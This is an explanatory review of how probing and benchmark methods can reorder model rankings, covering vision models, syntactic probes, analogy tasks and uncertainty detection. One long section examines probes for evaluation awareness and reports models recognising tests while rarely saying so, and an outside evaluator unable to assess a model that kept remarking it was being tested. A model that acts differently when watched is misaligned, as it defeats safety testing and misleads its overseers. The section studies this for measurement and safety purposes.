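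Marks and colleagues dispute the usual explanation for these differences. Masked models gain more from fine-tuning in their data, but most of them are ViTs, while many contrastive models are ResNets, an older convolutional design. The ViT versions of DINO and MoCo v3 had higher fine-tuned scores relative to their linear scores than the ResNet versions did, so Marks and colleagues attribute the pattern to the network design rather than the training method. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons such as MAE with BYOL, but it can't explain why MAE and MoCo v3 swap ranks, because both are ViTs of the same size.

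### Ready-made features or a format that is cheap to change

The case for linear probing rests on how people use these models. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues argue that most users lack the large amounts of data, computing power and expertise that fine-tuning requires. For someone who wants to use a model's features without fine-tuning, MAE's lower score reflects a real disadvantage. *MJEPA* (2026), a study of models for sound and video, adds that developers often deploy such networks frozen, and that results after fine-tuning depend on both the quality of the original features and what the network learns during fine-tuning.

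Rankings from fine-tuning also poorly predict how models rank on other datasets. Marks and colleagues found that linear-probe scores on ImageNet were the best predictor on average, with a correlation of 0.85. When models were fine-tuned on another dataset, linear probing and k-NN on ImageNet still predicted their ranking better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet did, and fine-tuning with only 10% of the ImageNet labels predicted it best.

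Kaiming He and colleagues object that linear probes overlook strong non-linear features, which are a main strength of deep networks. On this view, a linear probe penalises MAE for the format of its features. The learned patch weights give this objection practical support, since they raised MAE's accuracy by 3.8 points with 769 extra parameters and no change to the network. Anyone who can train a linear classifier can train those weights too. With only 1% of ImageNet's labels, they still raised MAE's accuracy from 39.1% to 48.3%.

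This seems to me the stronger argument against using the class token alone, but it doesn't justify fine-tuning.

*MJEPA* uses an attentive probe on a frozen network, so the choice of pooling is separate from the choice between freezing and retraining the network. Choosing the pooling that suits each model resembles Immer and colleagues' proposal to choose the best probe for each representation.

Learned pooling needs some labels, so it can't help someone search an unlabelled collection for similar images. For that use, DINO's 30-point lead over MAE with k-NN is the relevant comparison. Better pooling also doesn't always change the conclusion. Agrawal and colleagues trained attentive probes on only 210 to 3,150 labelled images per collection, and their findings about which satellite models beat their ordinary counterparts stayed the same.

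Published scores for different models often come from different methods. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) observed that most work on contrastive and related models favoured linear probing, while most work on masked and other generative models favoured fine-tuning. A reader who compared ViT-L models using each one's favoured method would see MAE, at 85.9 with fine-tuning, 8.3 points ahead of MoCo v3, at 77.6 with linear probing. When both are fine-tuned, MAE leads by only 1.8 points, and under linear probing MoCo v3 leads.

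## Evaluation-awareness probes that disagree about the effect of model size

Rewording a few sentences in a prompt can also reverse a ranking, even when the models, the probing method and the test texts stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than serving a real user. Of two studies that used nearly the same probe, one found that larger models score higher and the other found no consistent trend with size. A third study obtained both rising and falling trends from the same four models by rewording the prompts that define the probe.

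### Why researchers look inside the model

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

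Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether a text looks like a test may create the awareness the question is supposed to measure, because the question mentions testing. They therefore built a probe that reads the model's representations instead, and both studies of model size used it.

### Building and scoring the direction

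The probe starts from pairs of texts. In one pair, both texts ask whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation and offer the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". One text ends with the answer A, which points to a test, and the other ends with B, which points to deployment, the usual term for ordinary use. At each layer, the researcher averages the representations of the answer letters on each side and subtracts one average from the other:

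*v* = *μ*(test) − *μ*(deployment).

This is a difference-of-means direction, which the researcher then rescales to length 1. To score a new text, the researcher computes the dot product *h*·*v* for each word piece's representation *h* and averages the results. Texts that resemble a test should score higher than texts from deployment.

AUROC measures how well these scores separate test texts from deployment texts. If every test text is paired with every deployment text, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the test text scores higher. Suppose three test texts score 5, 4 and 1, and three deployment texts score 3, 2 and 0. The test text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for chance.

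At some layers the direction comes out backwards, and an AUROC of 0.3 then separates the texts as well as 0.7 would. The reported score therefore ignores the sign and uses the best layer:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

The studies of model size computed it on 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests how accurately models answer questions about their own circumstances. Half of the texts are test-style multiple-choice questions, and half are user requests, such as one for a lecture on project planning.

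Nguyen and colleagues built six directions in a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, from different sets of contrasting texts. The directions' AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, so the choice of texts mattered a good deal even within one model.

### A rise with size, and families that do not follow it

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the probe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the score follows a power law, in which each doubling of a model's size multiplies its score by the same factor. They hoped to use this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But the correlation between score and size was +0.60, so a straight-line fit explains only about 36% of the variation in scores, which is low for a law meant for forecasting.

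They excluded the Qwen models, citing unusual results and reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and that GPT-OSS-20B's score depended on the chat template, the standard text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The developer's default template gave a substantially higher score than two alternatives.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objected that testing only one or two sizes per family could hide rises and falls within a family. The objection applies more to Llama 3.1, which was tested at two sizes, than to Gemma 3, which was tested at five. Manek tested 11 models and found no general rise with model size. In the table, B stands for billion parameters.

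| Family | Best layer's AUROC, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.756 (2B), 0.660 (9B), 0.586 (27B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.711 (0.5B), 0.791 (1.5B), 0.792 (3B), 0.690 (7B), 0.754 (14B), 0.730 (32B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.873 (1B), 0.694 (3B) |

Gemma 2 falls steadily, Qwen 2.5 rises and falls, and the highest score belongs to a model with only a billion parameters.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models reproduced the rest hardly any better than the others did. All 11 models also predicted the test questions less well than a set of comparison questions, whereas they should predict memorised text better. The comparison questions may have differed in format, which weakens the second check, but neither result supports leaving Qwen out.

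The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both tested, and neither found a steady rise with model size in that family. Their other models came from different families or generations.

A third set of scores suggests that the choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same recipe on some of the same test texts. Scores for the Gemma 3 models trained to follow instructions rose from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, in line with Chaudhary and colleagues. Scores for the base versions rose from 0.761 at 1B to 0.773 at 4B, then fell to 0.696 at 12B.

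Four models from this study also appear in Manek's:

| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.707 |

The Llama scores are nearly the same in the two set-ups, but the ranking of the Gemma 2 models is reversed. Some difference between the set-ups must account for this, such as the smaller set of test texts or the formatting of the prompts.

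### Thirty-six wrappers around the same text

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording matters. Noël wrote six passages that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then placed each around identical task texts. One passage of each kind makes a wrapper, and the contrast between the two defines a direction. Noël scored all 36 wrappers on four Qwen2.5 models.

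Three of the wrappers share the same evaluation passage, in which an oversight team watches the session. They differ only in the deployment passage:

| Deployment passage | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
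| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations use the logarithm of the number of parameters. The 7B model scores 0.047 higher than the 0.5B model with the agent passage and 0.054 lower with the private chat. The correlation of −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model's high score rather than from a steady decline, since the other three models' scores differ by no more than 0.002.

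Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Each evaluation passage gave a positive correlation with some deployment passages and a negative one with others, and the same was true of each deployment passage when paired with different evaluation passages.

Correlations over four models can easily be extreme by chance. To check for this, Noël split the test texts into two halves and fitted each wrapper's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.874, after a correction for the smaller number of texts. Each wrapper therefore has a stable effect on these four models, which is the kind of interaction between model and method that reverses rankings. The check doesn't show that size causes the slopes, because both halves used the same models and a peculiarity of the 0.5B or the 7B model would appear in both.

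Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, including models of up to 32 billion parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 | +0.939 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 | +0.999 | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 | +0.995 | 83% |

In every family, most wrappers give a positive correlation with model size. But a researcher who picked one wrapper at random would find a negative correlation about one time in six with OLMo-2, one in three with Qwen3 and two in five with Qwen2.5. Four to six models per family are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

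Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen after noticing unusually high scores for its small models, which they suspected came from contaminated training data. In Noël's experiment, however, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under exactly half of the wrappers. Contamination is a property of the model, so its effect should appear under any wrapper, and high scores under a single wrapper aren't enough to establish it.

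Noël designed all the wrappers, so they may vary more than the prompts other researchers would write. Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies fall within the range of the 36 correlations, which run from −0.988 to +0.939. This is weak reassurance, because almost any correlation would fall within that range.

Noël also attributes the opposite trends in those two studies to wording. The experiment shows that wording could produce either trend, but not that it did so in these studies. Both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues had released. The studies may have formatted the pairs differently, but the difference in models seems at least as likely to explain the opposite trends.

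### How far the directions agree

Noël also measured the cosine of the angle between directions. Directions from the same wrapper, built on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Agreement within a wrapper is nearly perfect because both framings surround the same task texts, so subtracting the averages removes most of what the tasks contribute and leaves the effect of the wording. A single task text recovered a wrapper's direction with a cosine of 0.9925. In the pairs that Manek released, the questions vary, and one pair recovered the overall direction with a cosine of only 0.138. Using many pairs makes that direction more stable, but it can't correct for a style of wording that all the pairs share.

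Two random directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine close to zero, so a cosine of 0.375 shows that the wrappers still have something in common. It might be a representation of being in a test, or a feature of the prose, such as the words for observers and scores that often appear in descriptions of tests.

### Test questions that look like test questions

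The test texts make it hard to distinguish these possibilities. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated test questions from user requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the test questions, while "write", "message" and "me" marked the user requests. A direction related to multiple-choice format could therefore score well without carrying any information about testing. The result doesn't show that word counts work better than the probes, because the classifier learned from labelled test texts and the probes did not.

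*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the effects of a prompt's format and its purpose in Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained a linear classifier to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chat requests. When requests were rewritten as benchmark questions, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to layout.

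When Devbunova trained the classifier on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. The retrained classifier also recognised every casual evaluation text, whereas the first had recognised none. But those texts were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents evaluation separately from format. Devbunova calls the texts an approximation and claims only that the usual probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that it is absent.

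### What a direction without content scores

If the two kinds of text differ in many ways, even an arbitrary direction will separate them to some extent. Let *δ* be the difference between their average representations and Σ the covariance within each kind. For a random direction, the squared separation, measured in units of the spread within each kind, averages about

|*δ*|² / tr(Σ),

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. If the difference lay along one dimension out of *d*, with equal variance in each, this ratio would be about 1/*d* of the separation along that dimension. Noël measured values two to three orders of magnitude above 1/*d*. Random directions reached an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, and picking the best layer raises the score further.

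Noël therefore compared the published scores with content-free directions. These use the same pairs as the real direction, but each pair's difference gets a random sign:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), with each *sᵢ* equal to +1 or −1.

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the representations of the two answers to question *i*. The random signs remove the consistent contrast between test and deployment but keep the same questions, model and choice of best layer. The idea comes from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which used random labels to show how much a probe could memorise. These directions involve no training, so the control instead measures how high the procedure scores without the concept.

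Manek's released code contains two ways of formatting the prompts, one with a system instruction and one without, and doesn't record which produced the published scores. Noël tried both on four Qwen2.5 models. In each of the eight comparisons, the average score of the content-free directions was between 70% and 116% of the published score. The average exceeded the published score in two comparisons, both with the 7B model, where the published score was 0.190 and the content-free average was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

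Noël then checked which published scores were at least two standard deviations above the content-free average. One model met this threshold with the first format, and two others met it with the second. A ranking by how far each model exceeds its control would therefore also depend on formatting.

Nguyen and colleagues had also run a random control, which reached an AUROC of only 0.517, compared with 0.816 for the direction they used. But they applied the control at one fixed layer, whereas the real direction came from the layer that did best on the test texts. Noël's control used the same layer selection as the published scores, which makes it a fairer comparison.

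### Which claims survived

Chaudhary and colleagues' trend held up in Noël's reanalysis. Noël estimated how much each model's score rises just from taking the best of many layers, and subtracted that amount. The correlation between score and model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561, because this increase, though typically about 30% of the reported score, hardly changed with size.

This test is weaker than the one using content-free directions, which Noël did not run on these 15 models because some have up to 70 billion parameters. Noël also did not repeat the study with other wrappers, so the trend has been shown for only one set of contrasting texts. Heidari and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a reason to expect evaluation awareness to persist, though they build their own probe from a different contrast, "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

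Manek's main claim was that the layer where the probe scores best moves earlier in larger models. In Qwen 2.5, this layer was near the end of the network for the 1.5B and 3B models, but within the first few layers for the 14B and 32B models. Noël could not confirm or refute this shift because the position of the best layer was too unstable. Many layers score almost equally well, so resampling the test texts moved the best layer across 26% of the network's depth in the typical model and 83% in the most extreme case.

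Two of the released score files appear to have their rows and columns swapped. The sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement the researchers intended, and Noël has asked them about it. In Noël's own work, a change in the invisible characters at the ends of lines reversed the sign of a headline result.

Noël estimates that differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for only 0.8% of the variance in their scores. This finding is about the measurement and does not settle whether the models represent being in a test. To find out, researchers would have to change the supposed representation and observe what the model then does, which this experiment did not attempt.

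### Three methods, three directions

The direction a probe finds also depends on how it is calculated, even when the prompts stay the same. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when the developer tells the model to begin with "Hello" and the user asks for "Greetings". They looked for directions in the model's representation of the prompt's last token that predict which instruction it will follow.

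They compared three methods. The first was the difference of means, *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average representations for the two outcomes. The second adjusted this difference for the spread within each outcome (Σ), using Σ⁻¹(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋). The third was logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier on labelled examples.

Two of these methods can find different directions that both work. Suppose the means of two outcomes differ by 1 on one feature and by 10 on another, and that within each outcome the features are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The difference of means is (1, 10). Dividing each difference by that feature's variance gives (1, 0.1). These directions are about 79 degrees apart. If the features are normally distributed, the first direction classifies 69% of cases correctly and the second 76%.

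In Llama-3.1-8B, the three directions were almost at right angles. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.022 between the difference of means and the adjusted direction, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the adjusted direction and logistic regression. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best layer, averaged over the two outcomes. The last row is for a classifier that uses only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which instruction came from the developer.

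| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Adjusted for spread | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| No representations | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

All three directions classify well above chance (0.5). But the difference of means, which produced the evaluation-awareness scores, does no better on two of the models, and barely better on the third, than the classifier that doesn't use representations. It may detect only which kind of conflict the prompt contains, while the other two methods clearly detect more than that.

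The most accurate direction changed behaviour less than a less accurate one. On four types of conflict, Llama followed the developer in 13% of its coherent responses. Adding the adjusted direction to its representations raised this to 16%, while adding an average of four logistic-regression directions raised it to 53%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a similar result for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, one direction best detected the concept and a different one best changed the model's output.

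## Probes compared with what models do and say

Even when several probes rank a group of models in the same order, the ranking can be a poor guide to how well the models handle grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 32 models, those that did well on one syntactic probe tended to do well on the others, but no probe predicted which models would be best at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

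### Three syntactic probes and a control

The 32 models had up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one, including those in the GPT-2 and Llama families, predict text from left to right. Seven, such as RoBERTa, use the context on both sides of a word, and four are versions of T5, which has one network to process the input and another to generate the output.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on each model, using dependency trees that an automatic parser had produced for the Penn Treebank:

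- **Structural probe**: Hewitt and Manning's matrix, which fits the distances between words to their distances in the tree.
- **Orthogonal structural probe**: a variant that replaces the matrix with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension.
- **Head word probe**: a classifier that picks the word on which each word depends. Its score is UAS, which takes direction into account, while the other two probes use UUAS.

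A model with better representations overall might score well on both a probe and a grammar test, even if the probe is unrelated to the grammar being tested. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe that ignores sentence structure. It takes two words of the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors.

### Predicting grammar scores from probe scores

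The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena. The two sentences in each pair differ minimally, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

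accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · (probe score) + error.

Both the accuracy and the probe score come from BLiMP sentences, and each model supplies one data point. A second version adds the control probe's score. If *β*₁ shrinks when the control enters, the syntactic probe was partly measuring the general quality of the representations. These are the results of the first version for all of BLiMP:

| Probe | Slope *β*₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
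|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher should score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores are unrelated. None of the three p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

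Across the models, Agarwal and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two structural probes' scores and a moderate one between the structural and head word probes' scores. The strong correlation is unsurprising because the two structural probes have nearly the same loss and read the same layer. The head word probe has a different loss and often reads a different layer, so its agreement with the structural probes is better evidence that both kinds detect something real about the models, even though their scores don't predict BLiMP accuracy.

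This null result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship among models that differ more in ability. The structural probe's figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28 with BLiMP accuracy, and with 32 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6. The models' overall accuracies range only from roughly 78% to 86%, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The 32 data points also aren't fully independent, since four are GPT-2 models and four are Pythia models. The study still gives good reason not to rank models of similar ability by these probes.

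### The one phenomenon that seemed to fit

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the regressions for each phenomenon, correcting for the 13 tests. Only anaphor agreement, where the model has to prefer "Many girls insulted themselves" to "Many girls insulted herself", gave a significant result. The structural probe explained 27% of the variation and the orthogonal probe 36%, while the head word probe explained almost none.

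The researchers suspect that this fit is spurious. The control probe, which does not test for sentence structure, explained 30% of the variation on irregular forms, such as "broke" against "broken". If a non-syntactic probe can fit one phenomenon, a syntactic probe's fit to a single phenomenon is weak evidence. Accuracy on anaphor agreement was also close to 100% for most models, so the regression had only small differences to explain.

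But the control did not predict anaphor agreement. When Agarwal and colleagues added it to that regression, the slopes of both structural probes barely changed and stayed significant. Irregular forms also depend mostly on knowing words, so it isn't very surprising that a probe for word similarity would track them. The control therefore gives reason to doubt the exception but does not account for it.

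The stronger evidence comes from phenomena that ought to depend on syntax trees. The structural probe's slope was −0.108 for subject–verb agreement and −0.028 for sentences such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" is the object of a later verb. Neither slope differed significantly from zero. Six of the probe's 13 slopes were negative.

### Checking the link that matters

A whole tree contains many links that have no bearing on a given pair of sentences, so Agarwal and colleagues also checked single links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb must agree with "prints", not "vase", so the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". In the sentences with "what", the critical link joins "what" to the verb that takes it as an object. The researchers took the two hardest sets of pairs for each phenomenon, four in all, and tested whether the structural probe found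 the critical link in the same sentences where the model preferred the grammatical version.

On three of the four sets, the probe and the model either both succeeded or both failed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is about what unrelated outcomes would produce. If a probe finds the link 60% of the time and the model independently gets 70% of the pairs right, their outcomes match in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, of cases. A high match rate wouldn't prove a connection, because if each succeeded 90% of the time, their outcomes would match in 82% of cases even if they were unrelated.

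A last test avoids this problem by looking within each model. Agarwal and colleagues compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right.

### Probing and behaviour across 337 papers

Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a review of the wider literature. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the share was nearly the same for each kind of grammar. BLiMP scores varied much more, with median accuracy above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for six other phenomena, including quantifiers and binding (what pronouns can refer to). Graichen and colleagues see this contrast as a further sign that successful probing doesn't reliably measure how good a model's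 syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that journals and conferences may favour positive results, which would raise the success rate for every phenomenon. They also sorted the probing studies into only three categories: success, mixed and failure. Probes with 75% and 95% accuracy could both count as successes, so the success rates might not show real differences between phenomena.

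The review also shows that model rankings can be stable. Graichen and colleagues ranked the models separately on each BLiMP phenomenon. The average Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.58, so about four in five pairs of models kept the same order. The correlation reached 0.82 between the rankings on argument structure (which verbs take an object, for example) and those on control and raising (which govern phrases such as "bound to be"). The exception was quantifiers, where the rankings correlated only weakly to moderately with the others.

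0.58 isn't remarkable by itself. Lehmann and colleagues' two ways of scoring satellite-image models had a correlation of 0.60, which was treated as a sign of disagreement. But those two methods scored the same task, whereas the BLiMP phenomena test different parts of grammar, so one would expect the models' rankings to change more. The range of models also matters. The review includes models as far apart in performance as RoBERTa-large, which was near the top throughout, and the much weaker MiniBERT. Models that far apart will rarely change places, while the 32 in Agarwal and colleagues' study were much closer together.

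### Analogies that a probe finds and a prompt does not

Asking a chatbot questions is a simpler way to test its knowledge than probing it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on two tasks. The rhetorical task uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. Given a phrase such as "strength might be weakened", the model has to rank other phrases from the same sermon by how closely they parallel it, and "health might be wounded" should come near the top. In the narrative task, the model is given a short story and has to rank stories that illustrate the same proverb above those that don't.

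The score is mean average precision. For each correct candidate, one takes the share of correct candidates among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. If the two correct candidates rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score for that list is 0.75.

| Model and method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompt | 0.18 | 0.35 |
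| GPT-5.2, prompt | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt | 0.91 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, are closed models, so outside researchers can prompt them but can't read their representations. On the rhetorical task, GPT-5.2 leads the small Llama model by 0.72 when both are prompted, but trails it by 0.03 when only Llama is probed. The second comparison is unfair because a probe might raise GPT-5.2's score too. On the narrative task, GPT-5.2 leads by 0.47 whether Llama is prompted or probed.

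McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama represents rhetorical parallels but can't draw on them when prompted, but their probe and prompts may have provided different information. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and in the paper's own baseline, ranking the candidates by distance alone, with no language model, scores 0.98. A probe that detected only nearness could therefore have reached 0.93. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this cue. A fair test would hide the distances from both the probe and the prompted model.

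The agreement on the narrative task is doubtful too. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, the prompted Llama model scored the correct one higher 49% of the time on the narrative task and 47% on the rhetorical task, about what guessing would give. Its average precision was higher on the narrative task (0.35 against 0.18), probably because the lists contained a larger share of correct candidates, not because it ranked them better. If the probe ranked similar lists, its own average precision of 0.35 was also hardly better than guessing, and the two methods agree only in performing near chance.

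### Six ways to find what a model does not know

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for flagging questions a model can't answer. Developers want such methods so that a model can decline to answer instead of making something up. One method, a trained classifier, reads the model's internal representations, while the other five use the model's output.

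The table shows the share of 1,000 HellaSwag questions that each method flagged for two models of similar size. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Method | When it flags a question | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives its answer a low probability | 54% | 10% |
| Stated confidence | The model reports low confidence when asked | 99% | 80% |
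| Trained classifier | The representations resemble those for wrong answers | 99% | 74% |
| None of the above | The model picks this option when it is added | 7% | 29% |
| More information | The model says it needs more information | 6% | 30% |
| Self-reflection | The model judges its own answer to be wrong | 44% | 77% |

Mistral has more knowledge gaps than Llama according to the first three methods, but fewer according to the last three. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but their other figures imply that Mistral answered about 63% of the questions wrong and Llama about 56%. A wrong answer isn't quite the same as a gap, because a model can guess correctly, but the first three methods seem to put the models in the right order. Zhao and colleagues tuned those three on 1,000 other questions with known answers, whereas the last three use the model's response as it is. How often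 a model says "I need more information" or picks "none of the above" may depend as much on its habits as on its knowledge.

The tuned methods get the order right but can still be inaccurate. Token probability flagged only 10% of the questions for Llama, even though Llama got more than half of the questions wrong. Part of the problem is that, for methods that turn a confidence score into a decision, tuning sometimes set the threshold as high as 0.98, which flags nearly every question, or as low as 0.01, which flags almost none.

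Zhao and colleagues stress that two methods can agree on as few as 7% of questions. This figure reflects a disagreement about how many questions to flag as ones the model can't answer, and it is almost no evidence about whether the methods disagree on which ones. For Mistral, stated confidence flagged 994 of the 1,000 questions and "none of the above" flagged 68. With those totals, the two methods must agree on between 62 and 74 questions, whichever questions they flag. At least 62 of the 68 must also be among the 994.

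The evidence of instability within each method is better. Zhao and colleagues made trivial prompt changes, such as adding spaces or shuffling the answer options, and measured how far the sets of flagged and unflagged questions overlapped before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. After shuffling the options for Mistral on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the overlap for self-reflection was only 0.46. Yet self-reflection's F1 for detecting wrong answers stayed at about 0.50 across such changes, so a method can keep the same overall score while classifying many questions differently.

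Not all of these methods become steadier in larger models. When Zhao and colleagues added spaces to the MMLU questions, the overlap for token probability rose from 0.60 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.78 in the 70-billion one. For "none of the above", it rose from 0.32 to 0.47 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.23 at 70 billion. These trends show how stable the methods are, not how much the models know.

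### Should behaviour have the last word?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend tests such as BLiMP as the gold standard for judging whether a model has mastered syntax. One reply is that behaviour may require more than the information a probe measures. To choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", a model has to link the verb to "prints", identify "prints" as plural, and select the plural form of the verb. The structural probe tests only the first step, so a model could encode perfect syntax trees and still choose the wrong verb. It could also choose the right verb without encoding a tree, for example by always making the verb agree with the first noun.

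This reply explains why the match between probes and behaviour shouldn't be perfect, but it doesn't explain as well why there is hardly any match on subject–verb agreement. If the link were a necessary step and the probe detected it reliably, models should do better on the sentences where the probe finds it. So either the models often get agreement right without the link, or the probe often misses a link that is there. The second possibility is serious because all three probes are linear and would miss a link that a model stores in another form.

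A single behavioural test is limited too. Graichen and colleagues point out that BLiMP covers only what fits into pairs of nearly identical sentences, and that it gives equal weight to sets that differ in difficulty and importance. Models match or outperform people on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, but this may be because the violations in BLiMP's examples are easy to spot.

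The scoring rule also differs between models. For a left-to-right model, Agarwal and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of each word given the words before it. RoBERTa doesn't produce those probabilities, so they hid one word at a time and multiplied the probabilities of each hidden word given the rest of the sentence. This matters for the old question of whether models like BERT learn more syntax than models like GPT-2. In the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, left-to-right models scored about 9 points lower on BLiMP after adjustment for the amount of training data. They suggest that training on both sides of the context produces better representations of sentences. But some of the 9-point gap could come from the scoring rule, much as some of GPT-2's probe scores came from the direction of its attention.

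BLiMP is still a better guide than a probe for choosing a model to write or judge English sentences, because it measures something close to that use. But as a measure of what a model has learned, a low BLiMP score is as ambiguous as a low probe score, since the model might have knowledge that the test doesn't detect.

### Information that is available and information that is used

Neither a probe nor a behavioural test shows whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. Researchers test this by intervening on the representation. They change it while the model is running, let the later layers run on the changed version, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

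Suppose a representation contains two values, and both are +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. A probe can classify the subject perfectly as singular or plural from either value. If the later layers use only the second, setting the first to 0 has no effect on the verb, while flipping the second from +1 to −1 changes "aggravate" to "aggravates". A probe can therefore succeed using the first value even though the model doesn't use it.

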